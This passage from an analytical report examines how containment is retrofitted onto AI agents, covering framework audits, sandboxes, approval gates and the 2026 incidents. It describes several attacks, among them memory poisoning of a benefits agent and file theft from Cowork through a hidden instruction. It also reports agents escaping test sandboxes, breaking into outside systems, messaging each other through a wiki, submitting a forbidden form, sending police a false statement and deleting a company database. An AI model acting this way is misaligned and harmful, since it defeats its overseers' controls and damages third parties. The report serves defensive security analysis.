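- proof of who sent each message between agents
- monitoring that can detect and contain unusual behaviour

None of the three systems met any requirement without extra configuration. With it, a developer could at least partly meet five requirements in the OpenAI Agents SDK, four in LangChain and one in AutoGPT. The audit relied on documents, source code and earlier security studies, and recorded whether a mechanism existed, not how well it worked.

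The requirements are strict. LangChain, for example, lets a developer list an agent's tools, but it failed the second requirement because it had no limits on how often or how long the agent could use them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports that LangChain, LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe all restrict which tools an agent can call. But by default, none of them checks the details of each call against a fixed rule and refuses the call if no rule allows it. An invoice assistant built with these defaults could not call a tool its owner never installed, but its payment tool would accept the thief's account number.

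Other frameworks have more protections built in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a permission system in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and sandboxed code execution in Microsoft's AutoGen. Developers using either one still have to add their own limits on the authority one agent passes to another.

Some missing parts of the safety architecture are easy to add. Hossain and colleagues used LangChain to build a simulated agent that decided applications for welfare benefits, then placed a false policy note in its memory telling it to refuse applicants from one region whose incomes were below $30,000. With each of three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, the agent reversed every correct decision that the note targeted. More capable models followed the false rule as consistently as a small one because it was already in the agent's memory.

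An official who watched only the overall accuracy would probably have missed the damage. Under more complicated eligibility rules, an agent using GPT-4o-mini decided 92.5% of cases correctly before the attack and 90% afterwards, but wrongful refusals in the targeted region rose from 25% to 87.5%.

Hossain and colleagues then added two small pieces of ordinary software around LangChain, without changing LangChain. The first checked the source and wording of each note before the agent could save it. It eliminated the attack's effect on four of the five models tested, and for GPT-4o-mini it cut the share of corrupted decisions from 100% to about 17%. The second allowed only listed tools and approved file locations, and blocked all 100 unauthorised tool calls in the test. Both took less than 0.2 milliseconds per call.

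The tool gate is more convincing than the memory check. It checks facts that an attacker cannot reword, such as a file's location, whereas the memory check searches for suspicious phrases, and its designers admit that different wording could get past it. The attackers in the experiment did not adapt to either defence. All 100 calls used to test the gate were attacks, so that test doesn't show how often the gate would block legitimate work.

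Another small change makes software act on warnings it already produces. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) describes five frameworks in which one component flags a suspected prompt injection and another records the warning, but the agent continues anyway. Stopping the run whenever a warning appeared cut the overall attack success rate from 48.3% to 10.8%. This protection depends on the model's ability to recognise attacks, and 47.3% of attacks on xAI's Grok-4 in AgentDojo succeeded even with the change.

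Counts of flaws in agent software are less informative than these experiments. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports 617 security findings from an automated scan of six open-source projects, 269 of them rated critical. But scanner findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and only 134 of these were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. Some of the projects are also research tools that few firms would use.

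### Whether an approval request holds everything back

Even a control that a developer has switched on may do less than its name suggests. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested approval requests, cancellation and time limits in six open-source frameworks. The tests used small programs with no language model, so any failure came from the framework. Five of the six frameworks can ask for approval before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step ran while the system was waiting for the answer.

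The cause is that actions run in parallel. Suppose the invoice assistant's model requests two actions at once, a payment that needs the owner's approval and an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way. The framework pauses the payment but sends the email. If the owner then refuses the payment, the supplier has already received a false promise. The sixth framework, CrewAI, has no approval step before an action and collects a person's feedback only after the tool has run.

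An approval request holds back the actions that depend on it. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, an agent framework from the makers of LangChain. All 577 actions set to run in parallel with an approval request ran while the request was pending, but none of the 363 placed after one did. Developers can therefore reduce the risk of actions running before approval by placing every consequential action after an approval step, although this slows the workflow somewhat.

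The other controls had gaps too:

- When a person approved a paused run, LangGraph repeated any action that came before the pause in the same step, so a payment there could go out twice. Three other frameworks avoided this by saving completed work.
- In all five frameworks written in Python, some actions still finished after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.
- Time limits varied most. Some frameworks let an action finish after the deadline, whereas the OpenAI Agents SDK refuses to set its own time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt.

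How often this matters depends on whether models produce risky combinations of actions. Khan ran four models through LangGraph on three tasks chosen because they tended to produce such combinations, with the approval request and the consequential action on parallel branches. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the action ran before anyone could refuse it. This happened every time a model produced the combination. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none.

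Ordinary work seems to trigger the fault less often. On an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks, two models mostly looked up information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. But GPT-4o requested two changes together in 9 of the 52 batches that contained an action needing approval. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, mostly in LangGraph, but no user described an action that ran while they were deciding whether to approve another. An owner might never learn that this had happened, so we can't tell from the reports how common it is.

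Khan's repair is a separate program, SoundGate, which must release each action before it takes effect. With it in place, none of the 1,200 runs let an action through during the pause. SoundGate added about a millisecond to each change the agent made and refused no legitimate changes on the customer-service benchmark. The fix is small and well tested, but it works only if every action goes through it, so Khan adds network restrictions that block any tool a developer forgets to connect. He designed both the audit and the remedy, so independent tests would strengthen the case for SoundGate.

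### Whether narrow agents are easier to retrofit

The debate over retrofits usually concerns open-ended agents, which are the hardest to contain. If most agents in use are narrow, the practical problem is smaller than the debate suggests, but whether most are narrow depends on what one counts.

| Study | What it counts | Period | Agents with most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 86 systems, plus 20 interviews | April to November 2025 | Agents that companies build for known jobs |
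| Staufer and colleagues | 30 products | Up to December 2025 | General-purpose agents |
| Anthropic | 998,481 tool calls | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Agents that make many calls, especially for coding |

Narrow agents are common among the systems that companies build for themselves. The AI Agent Index can't be used to check this, because it excludes single-purpose agents by design. Coding agents, however, account for a very large share of agent activity, and many of them have a shell and a wide choice of actions. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A few popular open-ended products may therefore do more work than a large number of narrow systems, and have access to more that an attacker could damage.

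The narrow systems mostly meet the conditions for an easy retrofit. Their developers know the procedure in advance, so a gate can allow only the tools that belong to the current stage. The insurance agent, for instance, doesn't need to send email while it looks up a patient's coverage. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed wrote their own harness, so they can add a gate without waiting for a supplier. However, the framework audits don't cover that private code, which may have the same faults.

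In the survey, 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data, and 40% mainly served people outside the company. A read-only agent can still leak what it reads if it can also send messages. Egress control would address that with little disruption to a fixed workflow.

Nobody has yet measured how much legitimate work a gate would block in production systems. The AgentDojo results for precisely worded travel requests suggest that the amount could be small, but they come from a simulation. Many teams would have trouble measuring it, because three-quarters of those interviewed had no standard set of test tasks and relied on user feedback and on comparing versions in live use. Such a team might not learn that a gate was blocking legitimate work until users complained.

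A narrow agent can still have under-specified tasks, as the invoice assistant does, but it is easier to retrofit because its dangerous actions are few and known. For the invoice assistant, a single rule about payments covers most of the possible loss. A firm that uses a general-purpose agent only for invoices could make it narrow by removing its browser and shell, if the product allows it.

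## Products that added containment after release

A firm can take away an agent's browser or shell only if the product allows it, so most firms depend on the limits that suppliers build. Anthropic has described in detail how it limited two of its agents, Claude Code for programmers and Claude Cowork for office workers, and what went wrong. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that no single supplier controls, had spread widely before outside companies built containment layers for it.

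### Claude Code's approval requests

Claude Code runs on the user's machine, with access to its files, shell and network connection. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic relied on its users' expertise, since a programmer can usually read a shell command and judge what it will do.

Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the requests, which engineers call approval fatigue. The 93% approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands they approved. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic later tested 1,053 paid professional testers on dangerous commands. They stopped only 13.6% of them, compared with 89% for auto mode, Anthropic's automatic classifier. Paid testers have less to lose than programmers working on their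 own systems, and Anthropic had an interest in a result that favoured its product. But even if real users stopped three times as many, they would still miss more than half.

The requests also led some users to work with little or no protection. By August 2026, many had loosened or bypassed the checks in their settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two common ways of doing so. Some users set rules that approve every shell command in advance, and others start the agent with an option that turns off all requests.

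### How a sandbox made Claude Code more useful

In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox that uses two existing tools for isolating programs, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A sandboxed command can change files only in the project's folder and contact only approved domains.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the agent needs limits on both network access and file changes. A hijacked agent with an open network connection could send out any secret it can read. If only its network access were restricted, it could alter the system by changing files and regain that access.

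The operating system applies the same limits to every program that a command starts. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team, explains that this is important for coding agents because a gate can check a command before it runs but can't monitor or control the other programs that the command then launches.

The sandbox made Claude Code more useful because it reduced the harm a bad command could do. A project's tests, for example, are programs that could do almost anything the user can without the sandbox, so Claude Code needed permission to run them. Inside the sandbox, they can damage the project's files, which a programmer can usually restore from an earlier version, but they can't alter the rest of the computer or contact an unknown website. Claude Code can therefore run the tests, correct the code and run them again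 while the programmer does something else. It needs permission only when a command requires access to something outside the sandbox.

The sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Customers with different projects may see a smaller drop. Anthropic has not reported whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

The time saved by the sandbox also depends on how the programmer worked before. Programmers who approved every command save a lot. Those who had already turned off the approval requests save none and notice only the commands that no longer work, so they have the least reason to adopt the sandbox even though they are the least protected without it.

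### What the sandbox costs and leaves open

Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a May 2026 product documentation page, describes the practical drawbacks. Docker, a popular tool for packaging and running software, does not work inside the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running it outside. Linux users need to install extra packages, and the sandbox did not yet run directly on Windows. Anthropic considers the loss of speed minimal. Upkeep is the larger drawback, because users have to configure each new capability. Anthropic's engineers call the sandbox "safe but high-maintenance".

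Anthropic chose defaults that keep such problems from stopping work. The user has to switch the sandbox on. If it can't start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it outside. An organisation can disable both fallbacks in its settings.

Domain approvals involve a similar compromise. Once a user allows a command to contact a new domain, later visits to that domain need no approval. NVIDIA's red team considers this inadequate and recommends a fresh approval for every exception to the isolation rules. That would be safer, but it would bring back many of the approval requests that the sandbox removed.

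The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's own file tools follow a separate permission system, and when the agent operates the screen, it works on the user's real desktop. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire programming environment, including add-ons and tool servers. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read most files on the computer. Unless the user blocks access to a password file, the network limit may be the only thing that prevents its contents from being sent out, as it would have been in Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt.

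Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project and before any of these limits applied. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a settings file from the project at startup, and that file could contain commands. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it reads or runs anything of this kind.

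### Automatic approval becomes the default

Anthropic's next solution to approval fatigue was auto mode, introduced as a preview in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October the company announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps. According to Anthropic, users who had chosen a different setting kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch.

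If the sandbox is still optional, as it was in May, a user on one of these plans who never changes a setting therefore gets a classifier but no sandbox. Almost everyone at Anthropic also uses auto mode, according to staff quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026).

This is good evidence for the argument from adoption. Anthropic built a working sandbox and gave away the code, but made a classifier, which needs almost no setup, the default. The choice is weaker evidence that a classifier protects users as well as a sandbox does, because the published comparison was between the classifier and people clicking through requests. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it, and advises people to keep reviewing high-risk changes, such as those to production systems.

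Auto mode is stricter than some of the setups it replaces. It suspends the blanket rules that Anthropic can identify as letting the agent run any code. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to go back to asking the user for approval. Switching to auto mode gives more protection to programmers who had turned off every check, but may give less to those who read every request carefully.

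### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (2026) says it packages the power of Claude Code for everyday users. Many of these users can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so approval requests would protect them even less than they protect programmers. Anthropic wanted a limit that was always on and required no technical judgement.

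At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, files and programs. It could see the folder that the user had chosen and a folder of Claude's settings, but no other files on the real computer, and passwords stayed outside the virtual machine. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox can let a command run unsandboxed, so a persuasive hidden instruction or a tired user's click may lead to that happening. Cowork's first design had no program that could grant such an exception.

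The design made Cowork less reliable. If the virtual machine failed to start, the entire product stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, so that it runs directly on the user's computer. Code that Claude writes still runs in the virtual machine.

Anthropic also moved the local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These are programs on the user's computer that connect an agent to other software through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and tended to break after updates. Some could not run there at all because they had to communicate with databases or other programs on the real computer.

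Anthropic believes moving the loop has a minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits Claude's code. That is reasonable for code, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* shows that Claude now also reads files, writes files and fetches web pages on the real computer, where Cowork's permission system controls its access. For these actions, the user relies on Anthropic's software to apply the rules correctly, and no virtual machine limits the damage if it fails.

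Moving the tool servers is probably the bigger concession. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide which to allow. A malicious or badly written server could now affect parts of the computer that the virtual machine used to protect. Many companies that use Cowork may have someone who can assess that risk, but a five-person firm probably does not.

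Other controls reduce usefulness very little. A Cowork user can connect a folder as read-only, or let Claude add and change files but not delete them. With the second setting, the invoice firm's assistant could file new invoices but couldn't delete old ones.

### The move to the cloud

In July 2026 Anthropic brought Cowork to the web and to phones. Until then, users had to keep the program open on their computers while it worked. In a cloud session, the agent loop and Claude's code both run in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, so the loop is back inside the boundary. Each session has its own sandbox, which lasts only as long as the session. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change it.

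This product, too, became more useful when it added containment. Work continues after the user closes the laptop, and scheduled tasks run even when all the user's devices are off. The main drawback is reduced privacy, because any file Claude opens goes to Anthropic's servers. Claude can reach folders on the user's computer only while the desktop program is open.

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic removed the option for Pro, Max and Ultra users to run new Cowork tasks only on their own computers. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that users can't switch back and refers those who want to run tasks locally to Claude Code. The page presents the cloud mainly as a convenience and does not give security as the reason for the change. Still, the change shows how quickly a supplier that runs the service can alter the containment around an agent people already use.

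### A leak through an approved domain

Cowork's virtual machine had to allow traffic to Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, because the product can't work without it. But the API also accepts file uploads from any customer. In an attack that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was an approved domain.

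Anthropic added a second proxy that checks whose account a request uses. When Cowork starts a session, the virtual machine receives a token, a temporary code that identifies the session. The new proxy passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry that token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Anthropic placed the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. But a program that took control of the virtual machine might also be able to interfere with the proxy.

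Anthropic now thinks of an approved domain as permission to use everything the domain offers. Checking the account as well as the address makes egress control more like a policy gate, and someone has to write that check for each service that could carry data out. Anthropic could write one for its own API because it knows exactly what a legitimate request looks like, but the invoice firm could not easily write one for its bank.

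The leak was also avoidable. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reported it in January 2026, but the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already shown that Claude could leak data by the same route. According to OODA Loop's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, Anthropic at first dismissed his report and later accepted it as a vulnerability. The company's history of Cowork, published in May, leaves out this earlier warning. A small change closed the route, so Anthropic's main failure was launching a new product without that change.

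### What security teams could no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers to detect signs of an attack. This software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the barrier that contains Claude also blocks the software. An attack there might therefore go unnoticed, even if it would normally raise an alarm.

Anthropic's first remedy was to let administrators export event records, which may help an investigation but doesn't stop an attack in progress. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* objected that Cowork's activity was missing from Anthropic's audit logs, data exports and Compliance API, a service that gives companies records of how their staff use Claude. An auditor could not use any of them to find out which files Claude had opened.

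By October 2026, the Compliance API covered Cowork, and administrators on business plans could collect further activity data through OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring records. EDR software still can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine or in cloud sessions, which don't run on the company's computers. Companies have recovered much of the record of what the agent did, but they now depend on the agent's supplier for it instead of getting it independently from their own software.

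Benchmarks don't measure this drawback because they count only finished tasks. A bank or hospital that has to prove what happened to its data could reject an otherwise useful product because of it. The five-person firm probably has no EDR software and would lose nothing.

### Whether standard components held

Anthropic says that across its products, the standard components held up, while the parts it had built around them had flaws. The standard components include the hypervisor, which is the software that runs virtual machines, and isolation tools built into Linux or used with it. The approved-domain leak and Claude Code's early reading of project settings both fit this account.

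The claim is plausible because engineers and attackers have tested the standard tools for many years. But Anthropic is reporting on itself and chose which incidents to describe. Outside findings published in July 2026, two months after Anthropic made the claim, also complicate it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the security company Accomplish AI got Claude out of Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac using a flaw in the Linux kernel. Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 users were exposed. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not consider a second finding, on Windows, a security issue, because an attacker would already need to be able to run code on the user's computer.

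The Mac finding is the better evidence against Anthropic's claim, since the Linux kernel is one of the most widely used components in computing. However, the flaw gave access to the whole computer only because of how Anthropic's custom design shared the Mac's files with Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, and the later move to the cloud avoided the problem for users who no longer ran Cowork locally.

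Standard components are usually the safer choice, but they fail too, so a design should limit what an agent can reach after one fails. Anthropic followed this principle when it kept passwords out of the virtual machine, but not when it gave the virtual machine access to so many of the Mac's files.

### OpenClaw and the layers that came later

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers or servers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025 under another name, and it spread quickly in early 2026. Its owners typically send it tasks through a chat app and connect it to their email, calendars and other accounts. It can also run shell commands, so it is an open-ended agent with a large blast radius.

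The spread of such software is hard to measure. Anyone can copy it without telling its developers, and download counts include copies that nobody uses. A scan of the internet finds only the installations that outsiders can reach. Neither download counts nor scans show how many owners have limited what their agent can do.

NVIDIA later built two products for containing agents of this kind. OpenShell is a runtime, which here means software that starts an agent inside a controlled environment and enforces rules on it. NemoClaw is a ready-made package that combines OpenClaw with OpenShell and default settings. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* describes how OpenShell works:

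1. OpenShell creates an isolated environment and loads the rules before the agent starts.
2. The harness starts inside that environment, and so do its add-ons, tool servers and any code the model writes.
3. If the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets its own environment, with limits it can't exceed.
4. Actions that affect anything outside have to pass a check that the agent can't alter.

NVIDIA argues that an agent that had to call the security layer as a tool could fail to do so. Starting the agent inside the layer prevents this. The design works with different harnesses and models, so the owner can contain an existing agent without rewriting it. It also keeps tool servers inside the boundary, although Anthropic's experience suggests that some of them won't work there.

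NVIDIA suggests different limits for agents that do different jobs. A coding agent that works with disposable data needs restricted network access and no passwords to live systems. An agent that changes live systems needs access limited to the current task, independent checks, and human approval for serious actions. By this standard, an OpenClaw installation with access to its owner's real email and bank account belongs in the second group, even though its owner may be one person with no security training.

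NVIDIA is describing its own products, and it gives no figures for how many people use them. *Sandboxing and AI*, by the security engineer akingscote (2026), covers 18 products and services, including OpenShell and offerings from Docker, Cloudflare and Microsoft. Some are complete sandboxes and others only monitor what programs do. He thinks ready-made sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a user's own machine, but he calls the range of options "exhausting". An OpenClaw owner would have to choose one, install it and adjust its rules whenever a task failed, so the number of products available is weak evidence of how many agents have been contained.

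### Accounts the owner has connected

A sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing an account that the owner has connected to it. An owner might run OpenClaw in a virtual machine with no personal files, then give it access to email so it can answer messages. A hidden instruction could still make it forward private messages or write to customers in the owner's name.

Anthropic designed Cowork so that a hijacked Claude could damage only the chosen folder, but it accepts that this holds only until the user connects other services. Anthropic's internal log includes a case with no attacker, in which Claude misread an instruction about tidying up a project and deleted parts of the project from a shared server. Claude had legitimate access to that server, so hiding the rest of the computer would not have prevented the deletion.

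Such misuse is also hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic notes that if a hidden instruction leads Claude to send data through a connected service, the service's records show only a successful request from an authorised user. The company therefore scans tool outputs before the model reads them, although this slows the agent down and doesn't catch everything.

Supporters of containment reply that the owner can connect less powerful accounts. An agent that can read a database but not change it can't delete records, whatever instructions it receives. Claude Code's web version applies this idea to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is sending changes to the agreed branch, a separate copy of the project, and only then adds the real credential and forwards the request. The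 agent can still do its work but can't overwrite other branches.

This arrangement combines two protections. Keeping the real credential away from the agent prevents theft, but the agent can still misuse it if the proxy will perform any action the credential allows. The check on the branch prevents that misuse. Cowork's cloud sessions also keep the credentials for connected services out of the sandbox, but whether Claude can send a harmful email still depends on the email tool's permissions.

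Narrow credentials also depend on what the other service offers. If a mail provider offers only full access, the owner can't let an agent write drafts without also letting it send them. A gate in front of the mail service can hold each message until the owner approves it. Business customers can require Cowork to request fresh approval for every tool call that needs permission, but an office that receives dozens of requests a day will soon have the same approval fatigue as Claude Code's first users. The gate helps more if it requires approval only in unusual cases, such as a first message to a new address.

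The reply is therefore strongest for connected accounts with a few predictable uses. The invoice assistant could have a bank credential that only allows payments to suppliers on the list, up to the weekly cap. An OpenClaw owner who wants the agent to "handle my email" can't narrow the account in the same way, because the request includes answering strangers and sharing information with them.

### Who controls the protection

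The three products differ less in the technology available to them than in who decides whether people use it.

| Product | Who controls updates | Protection by default | Whether the user can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Auto mode on Pro, Max and Team plans, with an optional sandbox | Yes, unless the organisation's settings prevent it |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic | A virtual machine or cloud sandbox | No, but the user can connect more folders and services |
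| OpenClaw | Each owner | The owner's own permissions, unless the owner adds a layer | Yes |

Because Anthropic controls Cowork's updates, it fixed the approved-domain leak without asking users to configure anything. It also moved the tool servers out of the virtual machine through the same control, which reduced protection. Customers of such a product get improvements without effort but must accept the supplier's judgement about which limits are worth keeping.

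OpenClaw's owners, by contrast, control their own containment. They can add a stricter layer than any supplier would impose, and nobody can weaken it without their consent. But a better default in a new version protects only those who install it, and owners can change the code to remove any limit that annoys them. Strong containment will probably reach the most careful owners before the careless ones who need it more.

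Cowork's case suggests that people will use an agent with compulsory containment if it still does their work. It doesn't show that they prefer containment, since Cowork's users had no uncontained version to choose. Claude Code's users could turn off the checks that interrupted them, and many did. A supplier that wants a limit to stay on can therefore either remove the option to turn it off, as Anthropic did in Cowork, or make the contained agent more pleasant to use than the uncontained one, as the sandbox did for programmers tired of approving commands.

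## Incidents of 2026 and how they are read

OpenAI and Anthropic decide how to contain their customers' agents and also have to contain their own. Several times in 2026, their own agents reached external systems that the companies had not intended them to touch. Some observers blame ordinary security mistakes that known practices would have prevented. Others think that as agents grow more capable, they get past boundaries that contained earlier ones. If they are right, a retrofit that works today could fail with next year's model. People also disagree about how much the incidents reveal about agents in commercial use, because most happened in laboratory tests.

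### A deleted database

One failure did happen in ordinary business, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The firm used Cursor, a coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent deleted PocketOS's live database and backups with a single request to Railway, the firm's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours.

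TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS had let the agent work on live systems instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. Nothing stood between the agent and the live data, so no boundary failed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, blames both the agent and Railway. Crane has an interest in spreading the blame, but the basic facts point to an old problem. A credential that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the loss whatever the model did, and backups that the same credential couldn't delete would have let the company recover the data.

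### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes without internet access, and OpenAI intended each one to work alone. They needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service it hosted on its own network. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, these controls balanced security against usefulness, given the threats the company expected at the time.

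The agents breached the boundary through previously unknown flaws in the package service, and they also used the service to exchange messages. OpenAI's two accounts of the incident give this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team notices some of the activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym run. Staff on call decide the run need not stop. |
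| 5 July | OpenAI takes the package service offline after it crashes, then repairs and rebuilds it. |
| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the intrusion. |

Almost eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the end of the tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. By then the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

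OpenAI has since removed the package service from that environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one failure should not open a path to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that software now monitors the written reasoning of the company's most capable models in training runs and tests that involve tools. If a severe alert arrives and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI says the work has delayed its research and cost a great deal.

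### Tests that were never sealed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the environment misconfigured and the internet open. The models therefore did not have to break out of the test environment, and they used basic techniques to get into the organisations' systems.

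The earliest of these three incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic stopped all its security tests the day it started looking and identified all three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it reached had not detected anything. Anthropic's first review missed a batch of records. SecurityWeek reports that this batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four happened in environments from the same supplier.

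The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and kept attacking. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned itself back into believing that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model broke into its target, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

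Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before every test and to confirm that each task can be solved. A new classifier blocks attempts to escape from Anthropic's own tests, ends the task and alerts a person. Instructions to the model should set a rule, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making a claim about the environment that may be false.

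On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. The model therefore exceeded its authority without any network boundary failing.

### Incidents in September and October

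OpenAI's agents had also misused access they were meant to have. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that an outside group, Nightingale Collective, found about 18,000 posts by self-identified OpenAI agents on a small German wiki. The agents were doing web research and had turned the wiki into a message board. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the group published its findings on 4 September.

A network boundary failed again on 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the breach within about a week and paused further training of the model. This response was much faster than in the summer, but the breach came after two months of work on the company's defences. The cryptographer Matthew Green mentions the case in an essay discussed below.

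On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions*, which extended its review to tests with live web access and the company's internal use of Claude. Most of the limits in these cases were instructions or restrictions in the tools and websites the models used. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), one model ran commands on a university's server after an analysis tool there returned an error. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had instructions to stop before submitting a real form, but it submitted the form because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. It also sent police an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder. The police system classified the statement as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

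Anthropic considers the harm minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. When Anthropic tested its new blocking tools, they stopped every reported case. This is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, and future ones may look different.

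The decision supports the case for enforced limits, since a developer that knew its models unusually well chose to remove their access instead of relying on them to use it properly. But few customers could do the same. A laboratory can run many tests offline and accept that they are less realistic, while the invoice assistant can't pay a bill without a connection to the bank.

### The case for poor engineering

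Security specialists had reason to see familiar mistakes in the Hugging Face incident. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed warnings despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) presents himself mainly as a referee of other people's arguments, but remarks that OpenAI's security team "didn't exactly cover itself in glory". In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and did nothing about it. In July, according to Green, the company rebuilt its server without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

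OpenAI's own report adds that many test runs shared one credential for the package service, contrary to the principle of least privilege. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and stopping the test then might have prevented the attack. OpenAI now says its reasoning monitors, had they been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. But staff received the June alert and let the test continue, so the monitors' warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

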